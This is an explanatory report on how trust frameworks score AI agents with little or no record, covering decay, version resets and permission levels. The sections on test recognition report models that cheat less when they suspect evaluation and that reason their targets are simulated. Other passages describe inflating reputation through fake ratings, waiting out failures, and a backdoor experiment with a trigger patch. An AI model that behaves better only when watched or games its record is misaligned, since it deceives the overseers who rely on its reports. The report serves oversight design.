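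On Base, a fake rating costs about a quarter of a cent, and one top rating is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. The typical agent there had received 70 cents in payments, about 259 times the cost of a rating. Identities are also tokens that owners can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record that another agent earned.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, and limiting the total influence of reviewers with the same funder. As a first step, the registry could report separately how many of an agent's ratings have this evidence, so that an overseer could count only those. A payment is still weak evidence, because an operator can pay its own agent from another account and get the money back.

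### How old evidence fades

Even if an agent keeps its name, its record can become outdated. Many systems therefore let evidence fade, usually by halving the counts at a fixed interval called the half-life. After two half-lives, Failing's record of 2 successes and 6 failures becomes 0.5 and 1.5, and its opinion changes from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.125, 0.375, 0.5). Disbelief is still three times belief, but half of the opinion is now uncertainty.

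An agent can therefore partly clear a bad record by waiting, though this takes longer than changing its name. Under the rule from the previous section, the overseer blocks an agent whose disbelief is above 0.2. Failing's disbelief drops below 0.2 after about 3.5 half-lives, or 104 days if the half-life is 30 days. It then gets another test but can't work alone yet, because that requires a belief above 0.8 and its belief has been falling too. An overseer who looks only at the projected probability has less protection, because if the base rate is above 0.8, Failing will eventually pass the threshold without any new successes.

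One way to prevent this is to reduce the weight of old results only when new ones come in, so that an idle agent's record stays as it is. But if each new test reduces the weight of all earlier results by 10%, the effective number of tests can never exceed 10, so u never falls below 0.17. With a reduction of 12.5% or more, even an agent that never failed couldn't get a belief above 0.8.

Fading evidence by date makes sense if the agent or its work may have changed without the overseer noticing. A company that offers a model online might update it without announcing the change, and new software libraries can make old kinds of bugs rare. But a six-month-old test is as informative as one from yesterday if the overseer knows that neither the agent nor its tasks have changed since.

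Making failures fade more slowly than successes distorts an agent's record, though some designers may want this so that a bad agent can't just wait for its failures to fade. Suppose an agent works at a steady pace and succeeds 90% of the time. If failures have twice the half-life of successes, its recorded pass rate will settle at about 82%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will look like one that succeeds 67% of the time. If failures are especially harmful, it is clearer to raise the success rate required for the job and let both kinds of evidence fade equally. A serious failure can also stay on file separately until someone has found and fixed its cause.

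### When an update or a new task should reset the record

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus two layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions, and the scaffold gives it access to tools and services such as memory. Changing any of these can affect how well the agent works, even if its name stays the same.

An agent's behaviour can change a lot between minor versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task built to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The tests took only a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.1's record would have been a poor guide to Fable 5.2's behaviour.

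After each update, the overseer can reset the agent's counts to zero but use the old projected probability as the new base rate. This is a compromise between deleting the record, which would let an operator clear a bad one with a trivial change, and keeping it in full, which would lower a much better version's score because of its predecessor's failures. An updated version of Failing then starts at (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 0.3. Its projected probability is still 0.3, so the update alone does not raise it. If the new version passes eight tests, its projected probability rises to 0.86, compared with 0.61 if the old record still counted in full.

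This also works for good agents. An updated version of Good keeps its projected probability of 0.9, but its uncertainty is 1, so the overseer knows to test it again. When an update seems minor, the overseer can rerun a sample of the old tests and keep the record if the results are similar.

The same question arises when an agent takes on a new kind of task. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and weighting each result by how recent it is and how thoroughly it was checked. In its example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles 10 million dollars. One agent has a 92% success rate over 500 debugging tasks but has done only 10 security tasks, which were checked by automated scanners. Another has done 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of them successful.

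The debugging record shouldn't count towards the audit. The ranking of the two agents then depends on how much weight the automated checks get. Suppose the first agent passed all 10 security checks and the base rate is 0.5. If those checks count in full, its projected probability is 0.92, ahead of the second agent's 0.83. If each counts as a quarter of an expert review, the first agent's probability falls to 0.78 and the second agent ranks higher. Chishti and colleagues rank kinds of checks by strength but do not say how to measure that strength, and they have not yet tested their framework.

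Keeping separate records also leaves less evidence in each, as in the earlier example of Mixed's two programming languages. A company whose data show that good debuggers are usually good auditors can raise the base rate for auditing when an agent debugs well. The opinion still shows that nobody has tested the agent as an auditor.

### When agents recognise a test

Test results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work, and models increasingly recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts this awareness at 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

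A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed models' awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. In peralice's experiment, adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. With the same line, cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

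An overseer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would therefore think it was honest 93% of the time on this task, but without the line it was honest 66% of the time. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warns that this kind of awareness makes evaluations less reliable as evidence and becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

Passing tests can be much weaker evidence of reliability when unreliable agents recognise the tests. In the earlier example, reliable agents pass 90% of tests and unreliable ones 30%, so eight passes in a row are 6,561 times as likely from a reliable agent as from an unreliable one. If unreliable agents recognise nine tests in ten and behave like reliable agents in those, they pass 84% of all tests, and eight passes in a row are only 1.7 times as likely from a reliable agent.

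When an agent recognises a test, a failure loses less of its value as evidence than a pass does. Without recognition, a failure is 7 times as likely from an unreliable agent as from a reliable one, and with recognition it is 1.6 times as likely. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a failure keeps about 24% of its weight as evidence, while a pass keeps only 6%. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the July incident and found that, in reruns, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation, and the figures above support that advice.

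The overseer can allow for test recognition by counting each pass as less than one success. With a weight of 0.25, Good's eight passes count as two, and the overseer's opinion of Good changes from (0.8, 0, 0.2) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief, which is right because recognising a test is not evidence of bad work.

If failures still count in full, this method can be too harsh on an agent that behaves the same way everywhere. Such an agent with a true success rate of 90% would have a recorded pass rate that settles at 69%. It would need a true rate above 94% for the recorded rate to exceed 80%.

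Giving tests a lower weight also doesn't help if there are enough of them. At a weight of 0.25, 800 passes count as 200 and give a belief of 0.99. But if an agent recognises the tests, running more of them won't show how it behaves in real work. Multiplying the belief by 0.25, instead of the counts, keeps the belief from exceeding 0.25 however many tests the agent passes. Eight passes then give (0.2, 0, 0.8).

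Choosing the weight requires knowing how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour, and developers don't always publish this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

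Evaluators can measure this by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, as peralice did. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulate work as a research assistant at an AI company and examine whether, and how readily, models can tell such a test from real use. An overseer can also check a random sample of an agent's real work. If the agent can't tell which tasks the overseer will check, those results can count in full, but sampling only suits work where a failure does little harm or is easy to reverse.

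## How AI agent trust frameworks treat agents without a record

The designer of a trust framework for AI agents has to decide what score a new agent starts with, whether to record how much evidence supports that score, how one failure changes it, and which permissions it grants. Several recent proposals start new agents at 0.5 but differ greatly in how they treat those agents.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes the shared memory from the first section. Two other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Drafts expire after six months, and neither of these is a standard. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a trust score that an agent carries with its identity document. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI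 Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that an agent's authority should grow or shrink with its record. In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Ken Schachter describes a system he built for agents that handle emails, expenses and support tickets.

| Proposal | Where a new agent starts | Evidence kept | Effect of one failure | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 0.5 | Counts of correct and total claims | Lowers the share of correct claims | Trust helps decide whose claim the memory keeps |
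| Hood | 0.40 to 0.60 | Time of calculation, but no count | Left to whoever issues the score | Depend mainly on verified identity |
| Sato | 0.5 on each of five scales | Number of sessions | A serious one leads to a proposal to cut authority | Promotion takes 20 sessions and a person's approval |
| Schachter | 0.5, with an uncertainty of 1 | Uncertainty | Counts as two failures | New agents write drafts for approval |

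### Scores that start in the middle

When two agents store contradictory claims in the shared memory, the system scores each claim by averaging three numbers: how recent the claim is, how strong its evidence is, and how much the system trusts the agent that stored it. If the two scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both claims. Otherwise, it chooses the claim with the higher score.

When two claims are equally recent and equally well supported, a difference of 0.15 in trust is enough to decide between them. New has a trust of 0.5 and Failing has 0.25, so New's claim wins. New and Mixed tie, so the system keeps both claims. Strong evidence can also make up for a missing track record. A database record counts for up to 0.9 and an agent's bare claim for up to 0.3. If New has a database record and Good has only a bare claim, New's score is only 0.03 higher, so the system keeps both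 claims.

An agent's first result has too much influence on its trust score. Trust is the share of an agent's past claims that were correct, so one correct claim raises a newcomer from 0.5 to 1, the same score as an agent that was right 800 times out of 800. If the first claim is wrong, the newcomer drops to 0, below Failing. The Wilson lower bound, which the system uses for high-stakes decisions, avoids this jump. It is 0.21 after one correct claim and 0.995 after 800.

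Using agents' records improved the results in an experiment on artificial data. With trust based on each agent's record, the system decided 58% of the cases, and in 12.7% of those it chose a wrong claim although a correct one was available. When the researchers fixed every agent's trust at 0.5, as if all of them were new, the system decided only 33% and made this mistake in 15.5% of those. The comparison doesn't show whether a long record should count for more than a short one with the same share of correct claims.

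On Hood's scale, a score of 0 is for agents with strong evidence against them, and 0.5 is for agents with too little history to justify a better score. But he leaves the formula to the issuer, the organization that calculates and signs the score. If an issuer uses the average of the Beta curve, Mixed also gets 0.5.

Issuers can also publish component scores, for example for an agent's past behavior and its reputation among other agents. A component can be "null", which means that the issuer has too little data, the component doesn't apply, or the result is pending. Null can therefore record ignorance, but it doesn't distinguish between these three situations. The overall score must still be a number, and readers use that number unless they decide to weight the components differently.

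Every score needs a time stamp. Hood recommends that a score be at most 24 hours old for reading data and at most 30 seconds old for a purchase. The time stamp records when the issuer calculated the score, so an issuer could keep a score within these limits by recalculating it every 30 seconds from the same three old tests. Readers would learn more from a field with the number of tests and the date of the last one.

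Hood's strictest permission rules concern identity. An agent whose operator has proved its identity, for example by showing that it controls a web domain, is eligible for everything up to and including financial transactions. An agent whose operator has only stated its identity is limited to searching documents and knowledge bases, unless it has an additional certificate. If only New's identity were verified, New could be eligible to make payments while Good could only run searches. Verified identity helps an overseer hold someone responsible and makes name changes harder, but it isn't evidence that the agent does good work.

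Whoever receives the score decides how to use it. One pattern that Hood describes is to accept all requests from agents that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person for review. With any threshold above 0.6, New and Failing both go to review. Review is sensible for New, but for Failing it may waste the reviewer's time.

### Scores with a session count

Sato rejects a single score because agents can be good in one respect and bad in another. He proposes five:

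- whether the agent's stated confidence matches what happens
- whether it asks people for help at the right moments
- whether it reaches its goals
- whether it avoids actions that it later has to undo
- whether it adapts after the system refuses a request

Each of the five scores starts at 0.5 and is reported with the number of sessions it is based on. The draft also includes a weighted average for people to read, but forbids using that average alone to change an agent's authority automatically. The average is flagged as low-confidence if any of the five scores is based on fewer than 20 sessions.

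A person sets a new agent's initial authority level, from 1 to 3. To move up a level, the agent needs at least 20 sessions on every scale, five scores above the operator's thresholds, no declining trend and no seriously negative event in the past 30 days. A person must then approve the promotion. If each session were a test, 20 sessions would reduce uncertainty to 0.09. Because of the session minimum, a high score from a short record can't earn a promotion, and New, Mixed, Failing and Good all have too few tests to qualify.

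The session count can exaggerate the evidence behind a score. In Sato's example, after 30 sessions, an agent that books travel has a score of 0.88 for asking for help, with no low-confidence flag. But it asked for help only three times. Three successes in three tests leave an uncertainty of 0.4, whereas 30 tests would leave 0.06. The system should count the events that each score measures instead of the sessions in which they could have happened.

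The draft penalizes agents for some failures they didn't cause. If an agent asks for urgent help and nobody answers in time, this counts as strongly negative for the agent's judgment. The system then proposes to lower the agent's authority by one level, and the agent can't be promoted for 30 days. This reduces trust in the agent because of a staff shortage, even though asking for help was the right thing to do.

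The rules for cutting authority also leave some questions open:

- Operators can make mild reductions automatic, but reductions after serious events always need a person's approval. An agent that has just broken a policy therefore keeps its level of authority until someone responds.
- One rule forbids recommendations when the relevant scores have a low-confidence flag, and another calls for a reduction after any strongly negative event. It is unclear which rule applies to a new agent that breaks a policy in its third session.
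- Scores drift back towards 0.5 while an agent is idle. One requirement says that a score must never rise without new evidence, but another says that a score below 0.5 should improve over time. Under the second, a bad agent can wait until it looks like a new one.

### Authority that grows with trust

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to agents that pass work to one another. Under its "graduated authority", agents with low trust face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with little intervention. These limits suit New agents well because they reduce the harm an agent can do while it builds a record.

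For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, the paper also allows standing permissions. An agent can qualify through a good enough reputation, but a new agent can qualify without a record, through membership of an organization or a current safety certificate. For high-stakes work, an agent gets access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.

If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions immediately, along with any that it passed on to other agents. Whether one failure causes a sudden drop depends on how much evidence there was before. With the average of the Beta curve as the reputation score, one failure has these effects:

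| Record before the failure | Score before | Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 8 successes | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 98 successes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

A system that reacts to any drop of more than 0.1 would cut off the new agent after one failure but not the other two. An agent with 98 successes would need 12 failures in a row before its score fell that far. A better way to detect that an agent has changed is to measure how surprising its recent failures are, and one failure from an untested agent is not surprising.

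Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can inflate their reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single reputation score with signed credentials for particular skills. An agent that had successfully translated 500 menus would still have no record on legal contracts.

### Storing ignorance with the data

jsonld-ex (2026) is a draft format for attaching confidence to data that AI systems exchange. It stores subjective logic opinions, so an agent without a record has the vacuous opinion (0, 0, 1, a), with a base rate of 0.5 unless someone chooses another. The draft gives the example of two medical models that each put the probability of a disease at about 0.7. One has an uncertainty of 0.20, which is low enough to act on, and the other has 0.85, which calls for more tests.

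As evidence ages, the format moves belief and disbelief into uncertainty in equal proportion. The projected probability still drifts back to the base rate, as in the shared memory and Sato's draft, but the reader can see why from the growing uncertainty. The format also has a measure of conflict, which is the same as dissonance.

Importing data from a system that uses plain scores can turn ignorance into certainty. By default, jsonld-ex converts a score c into the opinion (c, 1 − c, 0), with no uncertainty. A newcomer with a score of 0.5 in Hood's system therefore becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), a known even chance, and no number of failed tests can change that opinion. The importer can avoid this by specifying an uncertainty of 1, but has to know from another source that the 0.5 was only a starting value.

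Another problem affects well-tested agents. The format offers a fusion method, meant to guard against dishonest sources, that repeatedly removes the report with the most conflict until the average conflict is low. It measures conflict as Dempster's rule does, so a vacuous report never conflicts with anything, but two identical reports of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) have a conflict of 0.32. That is above the default limit of 0.15, so if five testers all send that report, the method can discard two of them.

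### An agent that has to earn its autonomy

Schachter connects ignorance and distrust directly to different permissions. His system keeps a separate record for each agent and kind of task. Trust is the average of the Beta curve, and uncertainty is calculated as in subjective logic with c = 2. There are four levels of autonomy:

- **Act alone:** trust of at least 0.85 and uncertainty of at most 0.15.
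- **Act after a delay:** trust of at least 0.75 and uncertainty of at most 0.25. The user has 10 to 20 minutes to cancel.
- **Draft:** the agent prepares an action and the user approves, edits or dismisses it. This is the default.
- **Restricted:** trust below 0.60 and uncertainty below 0.40. The agent can observe and report but can't propose actions.

An approval counts as one success and a dismissal as two failures, because Schachter thinks a mistake by an agent working alone costs much more than an unnecessary request for approval. If we treat the four agents' failures as dismissals, his rules give these results:

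| Agent | Trust | Uncertainty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.50 | 1.00 | Draft |
| Mixed | 0.36 | 0.14 | Restricted |
| Failing | 0.19 | 0.13 | Restricted |
| Good | 0.90 | 0.20 | Act after a delay |

New can show what it can do without much risk, while Mixed and Failing lose that chance. A rule based on trust alone would have to either restrict New or let an equally poor but somewhat better-tested agent continue. An agent can act after a delay once it has 6 approvals in a row, and it can act alone after 12.

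But the double weight creates a trap for new agents. Suppose a user dismisses an agent's first draft and approves everything after that:

| Approvals after the dismissal | Trust | Uncertainty | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Draft |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Draft |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | Restricted |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 | Restricted |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.25 | Draft |

The second approval moves the agent from Draft to Restricted, because it lowers uncertainty faster than it raises trust. The agent would need two more approvals to leave Restricted, but it can't get them because it can no longer propose anything. A dismissal of any of the first four drafts has the same effect. An agent that deserves approval 90% of the time has a 34% chance of at least one dismissal in those four.

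Counting a dismissal as one failure removes this trap, since one dismissal and three approvals then give a trust of 0.67. The thresholds for acting alone can account for Schachter's concern about serious mistakes instead. Double weighting also makes uncertainty too low, because it counts one dismissal as two pieces of evidence.

Under the published formulas, a restricted agent can also lose its restriction by waiting. Once a record has been idle for a week, the system shrinks it by 5% a day. The agent in the table would return to Draft after about 11 days and to Failing after about a month. Schachter says recovery requires a long clean record, so his system may have another rule that prevents this.

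He adds a second check, which he calls the value of information:

stakes × (1 − trust) × uncertainty

If the result is high, the agent has to ask for approval even when it meets the thresholds for acting alone. For New, with stakes of 0.9, the result is 0.45. In one example, a result of 0.050 is enough to require a draft.

The formula works well for unknown agents but does not account for known risks. Suppose an agent has a trust of 0.86 after 1,000 pieces of evidence, meaning users dismissed about 7% of its work. Even at the highest stakes, the result is only 0.0003, and Schachter treats 0.0004 as practically zero, so the agent may act alone on the most important tasks. There is little left to learn about the agent, but its failures still do just as much harm. A separate check on the expected loss would catch this risk.

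Schachter found that users often rewrote a draft before approving it, so agents gained autonomy on work that people were fixing. His system now gives an approval less weight the more the user changed, and counts it as half a failure if the user rewrote more than 70% of the text. He considers this the system's most useful feature. He also reports that one agent's emails got worse after an update to the underlying model, and that within two weeks the system moved the agent from acting alone to writing drafts. He observed this in his own system, without a controlled experiment.

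### Uncertain and distrusted training data

*PaTAS* applies subjective logic inside a neural network. It assigns opinions to the training data and to the network's parameters, which are the numbers the network adjusts during training. It then uses discounting and fusion to combine these opinions into an opinion on each output. Belief in this final opinion means that the output is based on reliable data and parameters, and is not the probability that the output is correct.

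In the first experiment, a small network learned to classify breast tumors as benign or malignant from 569 samples with 30 measurements each. The researchers damaged the measurements, the labels or both, and assigned the data opinions that matched the damage. They added random noise to data they rated uncertain, (0, 0, 1), and replaced data they rated distrusted, (0, 1, 0). The table shows the final belief when the inputs to the trained network were fully trusted.

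| Measurements | Labels | Final belief | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Trusted | 0.88 | 97% |
| Uncertain | Trusted | 0.32 | 96% |
| Trusted | Uncertain | 0.29 | 94% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 0.28 | 85% |
| Same data, rated (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | Same data, rated (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 0.11 | 85% |
| Any | Distrusted | 0 | 3–4% |
| Distrusted | Any | 0 | 41–55% |

The two rows with 85% accuracy are the most informative because they use the same data and differ only in the rating. Changing the rating from complete uncertainty to partial distrust reduced the final belief from 0.28 to 0.11, or from 0.17 to 0.06 with a stricter setting for what counts as a large correction during training. At a base rate of 0.5, both ratings have a projected probability of 0.5, so a method that stored only the projected probability would have treated them alike.

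This shows that the distinction affects the result, but not that it improves it, since the network was equally accurate in both cases. The researchers say that their formulas cause part of the difference. Combining two disbeliefs gives d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂, so two disbeliefs of 0.25 become 0.44 and ten become 0.94. Training repeats such steps thousands of times. The figures come from single training runs.

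The final opinion in *PaTAS* loses much of the method's initial distinction between ignorance and distrust. The method treats parameters like referrers, so bad ones lower belief and raise uncertainty but never create disbelief. A network trained on replaced labels therefore ends up with an opinion of about (0, 0, 1), as if nobody knew anything about it, although the researchers knew the labels were wrong and the network got at least 96% of the test cases wrong. The same loss occurs when an overseer weights a report by belief in the referrer.

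Another experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. In a third of the training images, the researchers added a small patch to the corner and swapped the labels of sixes and nines. The trained network recognized both ordinary threes and ordinary sixes with about 98% accuracy. But belief was 0.88 for threes and only 0.50 for sixes, because sixes depended on parameters learned from bad labels.

The network was right only 1% of the time on sixes with the patch, yet the opinion was the same as for ordinary sixes, (0.50, 0, 0.50). Marking the patch itself as distrusted raised disbelief only to 0.01. A user who blocks outputs with high disbelief would let these through, so watching for a drop in belief makes more sense with this method.

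The researchers also tested whether the method can detect wrong labels without test data. When they changed 10% of the digit labels and rated all labels as uncertain, belief fell from 0.998 to 0.682. Changing 50% gave almost the same value, 0.681, although accuracy fell from 95% to 83%. When they instead specified the share of labels in doubt, belief fell gradually, to 0.95 with 10% wrong labels and 0.81 with 50%. Opinions were more useful here when they included how much was unknown.

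An earlier method, DeepTrust, also uses subjective logic to judge a network from its training data. *PaTAS* criticizes DeepTrust for fusing opinions about different variables, when fusion is meant to combine opinions about the same thing, and for defining its calculation for only one layer. *PaTAS* doesn't compare the two methods because DeepTrust has no public code.

All these experiments involve networks that classify data. The shared-memory experiment involves language models, but it compares different uses of a trust score. Neither set of experiments gives overseers the same agents' records once as single scores and once as opinions, so neither can show whether opinions lead to better decisions.

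### The practical case for one number

Supporters of a single score can point to the errors above. Schachter's system has six thresholds for autonomy and six weights for edits and dismissals, which together restrict agents for being approved. A rule with one score and one threshold has fewer places for such mistakes, and staff can check it by hand. A single score also easily meets Sato's requirement that the summary of an agent's record make sense to a non-technical person who has to decide quickly.

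A score is also easy to exchange. Hood compares his proposal to credit ratings, where a lender can use a score without knowing the formula and can get scores from several agencies. Software that expects one number can keep working without changes, and a buyer can sort agents by score. To sort opinions, the buyer would first have to choose a base rate or some other rule.

But a common scale doesn't make scores comparable. Suppose an agent passes six of eight tests. An issuer that uses the pass rate gives it 0.75, one that uses the average of the Beta curve gives it 0.70, and one that uses the Wilson lower bound gives it 0.41. All three are reasonable, and Hood's draft allows any of them. When a buyer compares scores from different issuers, the differences may therefore come from the formulas rather than the agents. If the buyer had the counts of passed and failed tests, they could apply the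 same formula to every agent.

Issuers can keep most of the simplicity by publishing the number of tests next to the score. "0.50 from 0 tests" and "0.50 from 8 tests" are easy to tell apart, even for people who have never heard of subjective logic. If the score is the average (r + 2a)/(n + 2), the reader can also recover the number of successes:

r = score × (n + 2) − 2a

A score of 0.70 from eight tests, with a base rate of 0.5, gives 7 − 1 = 6 successes. The score, the number of tests and the base rate together therefore contain the same information as an opinion. The code for *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* already stores the evidence behind each trust value, so passing the evidence count to the negotiating model would be a small change.

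The count must include only evidence that tests the quality being scored. Thirty sessions with three requests for help contain only three tests of an agent's judgment. A hundred fake ratings, like those on the blockchain registries in the previous section, should add nothing to the count. A score that combines several qualities, such as the three or more components Hood recommends, needs a separate count for each, because an agent can have hundreds of results for one and none for another.

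The permission rule also has to use the count, which Sato's draft does through the low-confidence flag. In one of his sample rules, an agent may adjust sensitive network routes only if its scores are high enough and the flag is off. New and Failing would both fail this test, but the operator can see that New has no sessions, while Failing has low scores as well as too few sessions. A score and a count are therefore enough for the operator to give New more supervised work and stop spending time on Failing.
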